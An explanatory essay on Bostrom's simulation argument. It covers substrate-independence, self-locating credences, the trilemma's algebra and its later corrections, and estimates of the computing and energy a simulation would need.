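# The simulation argument, and whether powerful agents would create many simulated observers

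## What is a simulated observer, and what must be assumed to count them?

The simulation argument, set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), concerns how many minds like ours exist inside computers. Bostrom starts from a forecast, common among technologists, that later generations will have enormous computing power. They could use it to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors. If the people in those simulations are conscious, most minds like ours could be simulated, and we would have little reason to feel sure that we are not. Bostrom concludes that almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity, or almost no mature civilisations run such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated.

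### The basic terms

A simulated observer is a conscious mind whose experiences come from a computation that another agent runs. An original observer is a conscious mind that is not simulated. A brain in a vat that receives its sensations from a computer does not count as simulated in this sense, because the brain is real tissue and the computer produces only its surroundings. In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls such a being a biosim (Neo in *The Matrix* is one) and calls a being that exists wholly inside the simulation a pure sim. The simulation argument mainly concerns pure sims because they are probably easier to make in large numbers, as Chalmers notes in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024).

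An ancestor simulation is a simulation of the mental history of a civilisation at about our stage, detailed enough for its people to be conscious. The rest of the simulated world needs only enough detail to keep them from noticing anything odd. Bostrom calls a civilisation that could run many of these simulations "posthuman", meaning that it has acquired most of the technological capabilities that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. "Technologically mature" is a plainer name, since the definition doesn't require altered bodies. The definition sets no date, and the argument works equally well if maturity is hundreds of thousands of years away.

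Simulated people might run simulations of their own, so reality could have several levels. Base reality is the level that no computer is simulating. Bostrom writes f_sim for the fraction of observers with human-type experiences, across all levels, who are simulated.

### The argument, the hypothesis and the brain in a vat

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are simulated. The simulation argument supports only the claim that at least one of three possibilities is true, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to give a figure. He adds that readers often tell him they accept the argument and find it obvious which possibility is true, but that they disagree about which one. According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Chalmers puts the probability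 that we are simulated at about 25%. Godfrey-Smith himself thinks the possibility is not worth taking seriously and explains why in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023).

The simulation argument and the simulation hypothesis are easy to confuse with a much older doubt. Descartes imagined a demon who feeds him false experiences, and later philosophers replaced the demon with a scientist who keeps a brain in a vat. A sceptic who uses these stories doesn't need evidence that the demon or the vat exists, because your experience would be the same if it did, and so you couldn't rule it out.

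Bostrom instead starts by trusting what we have learned from science about the world, adds premises about what future computers could do, and tries to show that these ordinary beliefs commit us to his disjunction. He observes that an infinite universe may contain a few brains in vats, but as long as they are rare compared with brains in skulls, nobody has grounds for serious doubt about which sort they have. His argument therefore depends on the proportion of observers who are simulated, and a claim about that proportion needs evidence.

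For Godfrey-Smith, the argument is interesting because it claims that our own picture of the world predicts large numbers of deceived minds. He says it loses much of that interest each time a defender falls back on "who knows why they'd do it?" This seems a sound rule for reading the whole debate, because a premise that rests on ignorance of the simulators turns the argument back into the brain-in-a-vat problem.

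### Substrate-independence

A simulation can contain observers only if computation can produce experience. Bostrom therefore assumes substrate-independence, the thesis from the philosophy of mind that mental states can arise in many different materials, provided the material carries out the right computational processes. He concedes that the thesis is "not entirely uncontroversial" but takes it as given. He needs only a weak form of it. The thesis need not be a necessary truth, as long as a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious. He assumes that a program would be conscious if it copied the structure of a brain's computational processes in fine detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. He does not assume that every program that behaves like a human is conscious.

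Neurotransmitters and other chemicals smaller than a synapse affect thought, but Bostrom claims that they affect experience only by changing the brain's computation. If experience cannot change unless the firing of synapses changes, a synapse-level copy leaves out nothing that affects experience. If it can, simulators could copy the brain in finer detail, which would take more computing power. Finer detail would not help, however, if experience depends on something other than computation.

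The best-known argument that consciousness does not require biological neurons is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the old cell did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Replacing one cell would hardly end consciousness, and it would be strange for experience to fade while the person went on describing it. The conclusion is that the all-silicon brain is conscious too.

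The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects objections to the replacement argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Ned Block argues that it begs the question, because if experience does depend on the material, the replacement affects experience whether or not the person notices. Other critics doubt that exact replacements could exist. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, diffuses through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, and silicon has no metabolism. Godfrey-Smith adds that each replacement shifts the timing of something by a millisecond or so. This changes behaviour, so the premise that nothing changes on the outside is false.

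Chalmers answers that brains are noisy. A neuron could easily have fired slightly later than it did, so no brain can rely on perfect timing, and a simulation only needs to be humanlike. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, agrees that the simulation hypothesis never required perfect copies. He says he was objecting to Chalmers's use of perfect copies as a premise in arguing that simulated brains would be conscious. The point about noise makes millisecond differences less worrying, but it leaves open whether a computer contains the process that matters or only a description of it.

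Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain, and he denies that a machine has them just because it quickly writes the right numbers to memory addresses. Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer affect one another, so the pattern of the oscillations is present in the machine at some level of abstraction. They disagree about which level matters for experience, and neither has an experiment that would settle it.

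Seth is a biological naturalist, who thinks only living things are conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* he points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. He also sees a near-contradiction in hoping to upload one's mind into a highly detailed brain simulation, because if we expect a model to be conscious only when it captures the fine biophysics of neurons, that suggests consciousness depends on something besides computation. Separately, he criticizes Bostrom for assuming, without examination, that a suitable program would be conscious. Seth grants that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority position.

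Integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. On this theory, consciousness belongs to physical systems whose parts constrain one another as a unified whole, regardless of the software they run. In *Consciousness* (2014), its proponents compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. They suspect the computer itself would break down into many tiny units with very little integration. The theory does not require biology, however. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose physical causal structure closely matched that of a natural brain would be conscious as we are.

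The comparisons with rain and stars don't settle whether a simulated brain would have experiences. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, although a simulated storm is not a real storm, and the dispute is over which of these experience resembles. Kanai and Ma (2026) make this reply precise in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They distinguish a machine that an observer merely interprets as a brain from one whose own physical states affect each other, and respond to interference, as the brain's states do. They conclude that if consciousness depends on this causal organisation, any machine that has it is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that every brain simulation would have this organisation. On their account, a critic who denies that such a machine is conscious has to name the structure it lacks, which integrated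 information theorists and Godfrey-Smith have tried to do.

Seth points out that if he is right, the fact that we are conscious shows that we are not simulated. f_sim is then zero however much computing power is available, because mature civilisations could not run ancestor simulations with conscious people in them. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this by concluding that either something blocks the creation of many simulated minds or we are probably simulated. Godfrey-Smith treats substrate-independence as a matter of degree and thinks there is little of it. Artificial minds might then need special hardware that physically reproduces what brains do, which would make them expensive and therefore fewer.

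Someone undecided between these views must factor that doubt into their estimate of the probability that we are simulated, which cannot exceed the probability that simulated minds are possible. In Chalmers's example, a 10% chance that conscious, humanlike simulated beings are possible and an independent 10% chance that others create many of them still leave a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

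### Beliefs about which observer you are

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Most credences concern what the world is like, but Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, points out that one can also be uncertain about one's own place in the world. A belief about one's own place in the world is called a self-locating belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* has an example from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can learn every fact in both books and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in the library they describe.

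Suppose you and nine other people wake in identical rooms. Everyone knows that nine of the doors are red on the outside and one is blue. You know all the general facts about the rooms, but not the colour of your own door. The natural credence in red is 90%. Bostrom discusses a version with a hundred cells in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, and defends the answer with bets. If everyone's credence in red is 50%, each person will accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the seller's door is red. A bookmaker can buy all ten tickets for $5 and collect $9. If everyone is certain of red, each will pay $1 for a ticket on their own door, and the group will spend $10 to get $9 back. A shared credence of 90% is the only one at which nobody can guarantee a profit at the group's expense. The answer is the same whether or not anyone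 assigned the rooms by lottery, as long as the occupants have no evidence about their own door's colour.

The ten occupants are your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself when you ask which one you are. Members of a reference class can differ widely. Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher John Leslie in which an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you receive an emerald and do not know the date, you should bet on the later century, even though other recipients live at a different time or differ from you in many other ways. It is harder to say how far the class extends, and the answer can matter a great deal when the number of observers is uncertain.

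### When a coin decides how many people exist

Bostrom illustrates this with the incubator, a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man knows the set-up. If you are in one of the rooms, how likely is heads before the lights come on, and how likely is it after they come on and you see that your beard is black?

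Two main rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The coin is fair, so the probability of heads starts at 1/2. You are certain to have a black beard if the coin landed tails and have a 1/2 chance of one if it landed heads, so seeing a black beard lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you first give each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in your situation that it implies. Heads implies twice as many as tails, so its probability starts at 2/3, and seeing a black beard lowers it to 1/2.

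The gap widens with the numbers. Let heads create ninety-nine men, only one of whom has a black beard:

| Credence in heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Two men on heads, lights off | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two men on heads, black beard seen | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Ninety-nine men on heads, lights off | 1/2 | 99/100 |
| Ninety-nine men on heads, black beard seen | 1/100 | 1/2 |

Each rule gives an awkward result in one case. A man in the dark who uses SIA is nearly certain that a fair coin fell heads, with no evidence except that he exists. A man who uses SSA becomes nearly certain of tails once he sees that his beard is black, although there would be a man with a black beard whichever way the coin fell.

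SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. The ninety-nine-man case shows this if we add a million people who live elsewhere and know that they are not in the rooms. With the lights off, SSA still gives heads a probability of 1/2 if the reference class excludes these people. If it includes them, finding yourself in a room becomes strong evidence that there are many rooms, and the probability of heads rises to almost 99%. SIA gives 99% either way. Armstrong (2017) notes in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that SIA gives the same result for any reference class large enough to include every situation you might be in.

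Philosophers disagree about whether to accept SSA or SIA. Bostrom favours SSA, largely because of a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses SIA to conclude, before anyone runs the deciding experiment, that the physical theory with more observers must be true. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, prefers SIA and thinks we should consider accepting that consequence. Haggstrom (2022) regards the two as the main candidates and finds it far from clear that either is correct. SSA and SIA give the same answer in the ten-rooms example because the number of people is fixed. They can give different answers about simulations, because a world whose mature civilisations run many ancestor simulations contains far more observers than one whose civilisations run none.

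### Choosing when others choose as you do

A credence does not by itself determine what someone should do. Causal decision theorists rank acts by what the acts cause, while evidential decision theorists rank them by what they are evidence for, including facts the acts do not cause. Suppose two identical people in separate rooms can each keep a dollar or give it up so that the other receives ten. Each cares only about their own money and is sure that the other will choose the same way. On the causal theory, each should keep the dollar, because giving it up does not change the other's choice, but on the evidential theory, each should give it up, because doing so is evidence that the other will too and that they will receive ten dollars.

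Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. We therefore can't tell from someone's choices which pair of views they hold.

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, where each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. The two people who both give up their dollar are a simple case, since each can predict the other's choice from their own. Agents who differ need another way to predict each other, such as a detailed model of how the other reasons.

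## What does Bostrom's trilemma show?

In the simulation argument, Bostrom compares the number of people living inside ancestor simulations with the number living outside them. He then works out what would have to be true of civilisations like ours for the simulated people not to far outnumber the others.

### Counting simulated and original people

The count uses four quantities. The first, f_P, is the fraction of civilisations at our level of technology that survive to maturity. The second, f_I, is the fraction of mature civilisations interested in running ancestor simulations. A civilisation counts as interested if even a few of its members want to run a significant number of these simulations and have the resources to do so. The third, N_I, is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs, and the fourth, H, is the average number of people who live in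 a civilisation before it matures.

Take C civilisations at our level. Together they contain C × H original people who live before maturity. Bostrom leaves out anyone born later, because their experiences would not be like ours. Of the C civilisations, C × f_P mature, and C × f_P × f_I run ancestor simulations. They run C × f_P × f_I × N_I simulations in all. Each one replays a civilisation's history up to maturity, so it contains about H people. The simulated fraction is therefore:

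f_sim = (C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H) / (C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H + C × H)

C and H appear in every term, so they cancel:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations per civilisation, including civilisations that die out and those with no interest in running simulations. Half of all people with experiences like ours are simulated if the average is one, and 99% are if it is 99.

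Suppose that 10% of civilisations mature (f_P = 0.1) and 1% of those are interested in running simulations (f_I = 0.01), so that one civilisation in a thousand runs them. If each of these runs a million, the average over all civilisations is 1,000, and the fraction of people who are simulated, f_sim, is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If each runs only 100, the average is 0.1, and f_sim is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The fraction therefore depends on how many simulations each interested civilisation runs, as well as on how many civilisations mature and take an interest.

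A very large N_I leaves only three possibilities. Suppose f_sim is not close to one, and is at most 0.99. Then f_P f_I N_I is at most 99, so f_P × f_I is at most 99/N_I. When N_I is a million, that limit is about 0.0001. Two fractions that are both 1% or more cannot have so small a product, so at least one of them is below 1%. When N_I is a trillion, at least one is below about one in 100,000. When N_I is 100, the limit is 0.99, which hardly restricts either fraction. Given an extremely large N_I, then, at least one of these is true:

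1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach maturity (f_P ≈ 0).
2. Almost no mature civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I ≈ 0).
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated (f_sim ≈ 1).

N_I is the number of simulations that interested civilisations actually run. Bostrom takes it to be extremely large because he estimates that a planet-sized computer could simulate humanity's entire mental history with a millionth of the computing it does in one second. That estimate shows what a civilisation could do, which may be far more than it does. His definition of interest partly closes this gap. A civilisation that could run a trillion simulations but stops after ten has not run a significant number, so it counts as uninterested, which supports the second proposition. The second proposition can therefore be true even if many mature civilisations run a few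 ancestor simulations each.

More than one of the three propositions can be true at once. If only one civilisation in a thousand matures, but every mature one runs a billion simulations, the average is a million simulations per civilisation and f_sim is 0.999999. Most civilisations then fail to mature, and nearly everyone is simulated. Failure to mature keeps f_sim low only if f_P is small compared with 1/N_I, which is a much stronger condition than f_P being small.

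The formula counts only ancestor simulations. *Simulation Argument errors*, an online critique of the paper, points out that we might be in another kind of simulation, so f_sim is only a lower bound on the fraction of people like us who are simulated. Bostrom considers simulations of a single mind surrounded by "shadow-people" who have no experiences of their own. Because each of these contains only one person with experiences, there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of them as ancestor simulations for most simulated people to be in them.

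The count also assumes that the number of people is finite. If there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many original ones, the fraction who are simulated has no definite value. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom suggests using densities instead. One picks a point, finds the fraction within a sphere around it, and takes the limit as the sphere grows. If we might be simulated, the sphere should be centred in base reality, on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation. He adds that cosmologists need a measure like this anyway, because in an infinite universe someone makes every possible observation. A theory can then be tested only if it makes some observations more typical than others.

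The reasoning does not depend on anything specific to computers. Bostrom gives a parallel "terraformation argument", which concludes that almost all civilisations at our stage never become able to seed other planets with life, or almost all that become able choose not to, or we almost certainly live on a seeded planet. He says that to make the parallel exact, we would have to assume that civilisations cannot tell whether their planet was seeded, and that earlier civilisations have had enough time to seed many planets. The algebra is the same for planets and simulations, so the conclusion in each case depends on whether the factual assumptions hold.

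### When doomed civilisations are much larger

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the formula contains a mathematical error. The formula cancels H, which is valid only if civilisations that run simulations have the same average population before maturity as the rest. An ancestor simulation copies the simulators' own history, so the number of people in it depends on how many people lived in that civilisation.

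Suppose 999 civilisations never mature, each with 10^17 people over its whole history. One more civilisation matures after 10^11 people have lived in it, and it runs 100,000 ancestor simulations. The average is 100 simulations per civilisation, so the formula gives f_sim = 100/101, or 0.99. But the simulations contain 10^16 people (100,000 × 10^11), and the original civilisations contain almost 10^20 (999 × 10^17, plus a negligible 10^11). The true fraction of people who are simulated is about 10^-4, or one in ten thousand.

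A corrected formula has to keep the two populations apart. Let s be the fraction of all civilisations that run simulations, which is f_P × f_I, and let r be the average population of the civilisations that don't run them divided by the average population of those that do. Then:

f_sim = N_I / (N_I + 1 + r(1 − s)/s)

When r is 1, this reduces to Bostrom's formula. In the example, r is a million and s is one in a thousand, so the last term in the denominator is 999 million, far larger than the 100,000 simulations.

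That example does not refute the trilemma, because 99.9% of its civilisations never mature, which makes the first proposition true. Bostrom and Kulczycki describe another case in which all three propositions appear to be false. In it, one gigantic civilisation never matures, but many small ones do. Suppose the large civilisation has 10^21 people, and 99 others have 10^11 people each and run a million simulations each. Then 99% of civilisations mature and all of those run simulations, yet only about 1% of people are simulated.

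Bostrom and Kulczycki propose two repairs and consider either one sufficient. The first assumes that civilisations which run few or no simulations do not have astronomically more people before maturity than civilisations which run many. They give a factor of one million as an example limit. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If simulating civilisations typically have at least that many people before they mature, the others would need to average more than 10^17 people to exceed the limit. With a steady population of 20 billion, that would take about five million generations, or 100 million years. Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would die out or mature long before then.

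The assumption about population seems reasonable, but it requires more simulations than Bostrom and Kulczycki's paper suggests. Wehr found this while trying to write the repaired argument in formal logic (*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, 2017). Let N be the number of ancestor simulations a civilisation must run to count as having run a significant number. Bostrom and Kulczycki's main text mentions a population ratio of one million, but the proof in their appendix allows a ratio of N divided by one million. The two are equal only if N is a trillion.

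An example shows where a number of that size comes from. If "almost no" means 1% and "almost everyone" means 99%, the first two propositions are only just false when 100 out of 10,000 civilisations mature and one of those 100 runs simulations. If the other 9,999 civilisations are the same size as the simulating one, it must run 990,000 simulations before 99% of people are simulated. If they are a million times larger, it must run about 990 billion. Wehr proves a general lower bound for N, which gives the figures below.

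| Civilisations that never mature | Mature civilisations that run fewer than N simulations | Population ratio | Simulated fraction to be reached | Required N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 99% | 990,000 |
| 99% | 99% | 1,000,000 | 99% | about 990 billion |
| 99% | 50% | 1 | 50% | about 200 |
| 99% | 50% | 1,000,000 | 50% | about 199 million |

Wehr objects that the words "significant number" hide this. If a significant number means nearly a trillion, then a civilisation that runs a billion ancestor simulations does not run a significant number. The second proposition is then much easier to satisfy, which makes the trilemma less surprising. Wehr thinks the argument persuades partly because readers interpret its vague terms strictly in one place and loosely in another.

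The objection is correct about the wording, but how much it weakens the argument depends on r. On Bostrom's estimate, a planet-sized computer could run a trillion ancestor simulations in about twelve days, so a civilisation that wanted to run the larger number could do so. That many are also needed only if civilisations that don't run simulations are a million times larger than those that do, and there is no evidence for a gap of that size. If the populations are similar and we ask only whether most people like us are simulated, a few hundred simulations per simulating civilisation are enough, even if 99% of civilisations never mature and half of the rest run no simulations.

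### Counting only people at our point in history

The second repair avoids the question of total population by using what we know about our own place in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki invent a measure for this called the "computer age birth rank". It ranks everyone in a history by how close their birth was to the creation of the first 1 MHz processor. The person born closest has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Suppose your rank is one billion. Nobody else in your history has that rank, even if the history goes on for another 100 million years.

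The 999 doomed civilisations in the example still contain almost all the people, but at most 999 of those people have your rank. The mature civilisation contributes one original person with your rank and 100,000 simulated ones. Simulated people therefore make up at least 100,000 of at most 101,000 people with your rank, or 99%, which is the figure the faulty formula gave.

This repair works only if a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations contain someone with your rank, and the other histories do not contain vastly more such people on average. We must also have no further information showing that we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki illustrate this last condition with an example. Suppose we learned that every civilisation that ever runs ancestor simulations does so within a year of building its first 1 MHz processor, and that simulators shut down any simulated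 civilisation that takes more than a few years longer. We built our first such processor several decades ago, so we would then have evidence that we are not simulated. They say they know of no actual evidence like this.

Wehr replies that birth rank leaves out facts we know about our prospects, such as our living on a single planet where several countries have thermonuclear weapons. If histories with such weapons rarely lead to maturity, few simulators have a history like ours to replay, and people who live alongside these weapons are simulated less often than birth rank alone would suggest. Wehr is right about this, but the effect has to be enormous to change the result. If one in a thousand civilisations with such weapons survives, and each survivor runs a million simulations of its past, 99.9% of people who live alongside the weapons are still simulated (assuming equal populations). Including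 such facts restricts f_P to civilisations that share them, so we need to know how often civilisations in our particular danger survive.

Bostrom and Kulczycki mention a third possible repair, the doomsday argument, but do not rely on it. According to this argument, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who will ever live. If vastly more people were still to come, you would be surprisingly early, so you should doubt that they will come. If the argument is sound, it counts against the huge populations that cause the problem. But it is much more controversial than the simulation argument's assumptions, and the first two repairs don't need it.

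### What each proposition implies

If the first proposition is true, our own civilisation will almost certainly fail to reach maturity. Bostrom infers this because we have no evidence that we are safer than other civilisations at our level. Specific evidence about ourselves could override the general rate. For example, if we found a giant meteor on course to hit us, we should think our chances worse than average. He thinks the most natural explanation for so many failures is a dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanobots designed to destroy life.

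The first proposition does not imply that humanity will go extinct soon. A civilisation could stay at or somewhat above our present level for a very long time before dying out. It could also collapse and leave primitive societies on Earth indefinitely. Bostrom's short statement of the proposition refers to extinction, but every civilisation that fails to mature lowers f_P, whatever the reason.

If the second proposition is true, mature civilisations must be remarkably alike. With f_P at 0.1 and N_I at a trillion, original people outnumber simulated people only if fewer than one mature civilisation in 100 billion is interested in running simulations. An agreement among governments would not be enough, since wealthy individuals could run simulations on their own. Bostrom concludes that either almost nobody with the means wants to run them, or almost every mature civilisation has effective laws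 against it. He infers that mature societies would be very different from ours, because they would contain no fairly wealthy, independent people with the full range of human desires and the freedom to act on them.

The size of N_I therefore makes it hard to establish the second proposition by arguing about what most civilisations would do. Bostrom makes this point in an annotated list of papers in *The Simulation Argument*, in response to a proposal that civilisations avoid running simulations because doing so would endanger the simulators. He says that even if the danger is real, most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilisations accept the risk, or if some of their members occasionally ignore the common interest.

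If the third proposition is true, and our credence that we are simulated should match the fraction of people like us who are simulated, then we are almost certainly simulated. The universe we observe would then be a small part of what exists, and the world containing the computer running us might have different physics. Bostrom expects this to change little in practice, because studying the world we see would still be the best way to predict what happens in it.

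Bostrom considers which of the three propositions we should hope is true. One reason to hope for the third is that it makes the first less likely. However, a simulated civilisation that matures might run simulations of its own, and the original simulators would have to supply the computing power for all of them. If they would rather end a simulation than supply that much, simulated civilisations will never mature, and our best hope is the second proposition.

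### How likely Bostrom thinks each one is

If the argument is sound, your credences in the three propositions must add up to at least about 100%, so you cannot reasonably give 10% to each. You can give 98% to any one of them and 1% to each of the others, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one of these allocations over another.

Bostrom divides his credence among the three propositions based on a separate judgement that we have little evidence about any of them. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly", which gives the simulation hypothesis about a third if we ignore the cases where more than one proposition is true. Two years later, his popular essay *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom 2005) gave a lower figure, saying that a degree of belief of "something like 20%" would be quite reasonable. Digital Scholarship quotes him giving the same number to the *New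 York Times*, but only as a "gut feeling". *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a later article in *Analysis*, still cites 20% in describing his position.

A critic, Anthony Brueckner, misread Bostrom as arguing that we should believe we are simulated. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, replies that he thinks we are probably not. He gives no number for the FAQ's "substantial probability", partly because a number could suggest more precision than he has. These statements are compatible, since a third and a fifth are both substantial and both less than half. He has not published a calculation behind any of the figures, so they should carry only as much weight as his judgement that the evidence is thin.

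Because of the trilemma, new evidence against one proposition raises the credence in the others. If someone gives each proposition a credence of a third, treats them as mutually exclusive, and then learns that the first is false, their credence in each of the other two rises to a half. According to the FAQ, if we found hazards on the way to maturity that almost no civilisation could avoid, the first proposition would become more likely and the simulation hypothesis less likely, but if our own civilisation came close to maturity with no serious danger in sight, the first would become less likely and the other two more likely.

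The strongest evidence would come from running ancestor simulations ourselves. We would then know that one civilisation had matured and chosen to simulate its past, which would count heavily against the first two propositions and leave us to conclude that we are simulated. Conversely, according to Bostrom, anyone who is confident that we are not simulated should expect that our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor simulation.

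## Could a civilisation afford vast numbers of simulations?

The trilemma depends on N_I, the number of simulations per interested civilisation, being extremely large. Bostrom argues for this by estimating how much computation one simulation would require.

### Bostrom's estimate

Bostrom starts by estimating the computing power needed to simulate one brain. Engineers have copied one piece of nervous tissue in silicon, the part of the retina that enhances contrast. Scaling its computation up to the whole brain gives about 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by how often they fire gives a higher figure, 10^16 to 10^17. Sensory input adds almost nothing, since it is at most 10^8 bits per second.

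He then assumes 100 billion people who each live 50 years, with 30 million seconds in a year, which makes 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, simulating all of it takes 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is about 15 times too low.

The other side of the comparison is a computer with the mass of a large planet, which he estimates could perform 10^42 operations per second. This rough number comes from an unpublished manuscript, but it doesn't seem too high compared with Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube that performs 10^21 instructions per second. Matching the planet would take 10^21 such cubes, which would fill about a millionth of the Earth's volume. Drexler's figure leaves out cooling and power supply, which would take up much more room.

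With the corrected numbers, the planet-sized computer needs at most 15 millionths of a second for one ancestor simulation, and a trillion simulations take up to six months instead of twelve days. Even if simulating a brain took a million times more computing than the highest estimate, each simulation would need only 15 seconds, so a civilisation could still run many of them. The estimate assumes that computation is enough for experience, and that simulating the rest of the world takes little computing compared with simulating the brains.

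### Filling in the world where someone looks

Bostrom accepts that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. But he argues that simulators who only have to keep people from noticing anything odd could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. They might have to simulate large objects in inhabited areas continuously, but they could fill in microscopic detail when someone looked through a microscope. Because they would have access to every simulated brain, they could tell when someone was about to make an observation. If they made a mistake, they could edit the memories of whoever noticed it, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and run it again.

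An important exception to this method is any device that relies on unobserved microscopic events to produce results people can check independently. Computers are the clearest example, and Bostrom thinks simulators may have to represent ours continuously, down to individual logic elements. At present this would require little extra computation. If all our machines together performed 10^25 operations per second for a thousand years, simulating them would add about 3 × 10^35 operations, or 2% of the highest estimate for the brains. The amount rises as we build more and faster machines, and Bostrom notes that it could eventually exceed the amount needed to simulate the brains.

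### Vazza's energy calculation

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza thinks simulations are impossible because they would need too much energy. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he uses a limit from black-hole physics on how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy content. He combines this with the thermodynamic rule that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, which is lower for a colder computer. He assumes the computer is as cold as the radiation left over from the Big Bang, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and calculates the minimum energy needed to write down a simulation's starting state in three cases.

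| What the simulation contains | Finest detail | Information | Energy to write it once | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 9 × 10^101 joules | 10^30 times the energy the visible universe contains |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10^-33 cm | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | 3 × 10^52 joules | the mass of a star cluster turned into energy |
| Earth, coarser | 1.2 × 10^-21 cm | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4 × 10^28 joules | the Sun's output for two minutes |

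The first two cases include detail down to the Planck length, which is far too small for any experiment to reach. The third includes only as much detail as experiments have tested. Observatories detect neutrinos that have crossed the whole planet, and the most energetic ones have a wavelength of about 10^-21 cm. Vazza concludes that a simulated Earth would need this resolution throughout its volume to match the neutrino data.

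An advanced civilisation could store the coarser Earth, but running it is much harder. The simulation must advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, the time light takes to cross 10^-21 cm. Vazza assumes it runs on a black hole, the fastest computer that known physics allows. Each simulated second would take 4.2 × 10^13 seconds, or about 1.3 million years (he misprints this as 14 million), and about 100 million years if the black hole ran at a lower temperature. Keeping up with real time would require more power than converting every star in the visible universe into energy each second would provide. Vazza also considers a much longer time step of 10^-20 seconds, near the shortest interval anyone has measured. The simulation is still slower than real time, and the power it needs is comparable to that of a galaxy-cluster collision or a bright quasar.

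The energy figures depend on the computer erasing information as it works. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) points out that reversible computing, which avoids erasure, might allow extremely long simulations on a finite amount of energy. Vazza replies that error correction always requires some erasure. Reversible computing would also not make the coarser Earth simulation feasible, because the main obstacle there is the limit on how fast a computer can change state.

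### How far Bostrom's reply goes

Bostrom replies in his 2025 FAQ that Vazza misses the point by assuming a complete simulation. This fully answers the first two cases. Bostrom ruled out the first himself in 2003, and nobody inside a simulation could notice whether the Earth's core had detail at the Planck length. He adds that even if the simulators' physics allowed complete simulations, the same computing power could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones, so we would still expect to be in a simplified one.

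The third case is harder because the neutrino data are real observations. But physicists have only a record of signals from a detector. A simulator could produce a plausible record at the moment of detection, without following every neutrino through 13,000 kilometres of rock. Vazza's calculation assumes that a simulation must include the same detail everywhere at every moment, even if it matters only at a few instruments, and the simulation argument does not require this.

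Vazza considers simulating only brains, and sees no obvious physical obstacle to simulating one brain and giving it a detailed hallucination. But many brains, he says, need a consistent shared world, which requires a model of the Earth down to very small scales once people do physics experiments. Eliott Edge and Chad Brown responded in a formal commentary, Edge and Brown (2026), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, and explain their objection in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They say that Vazza asserts the need for such a detailed model without arguing for it, and that a shared world has to be consistent only where someone examines it. Vazza (2026) stands by his result in a Mastodon post and says he tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

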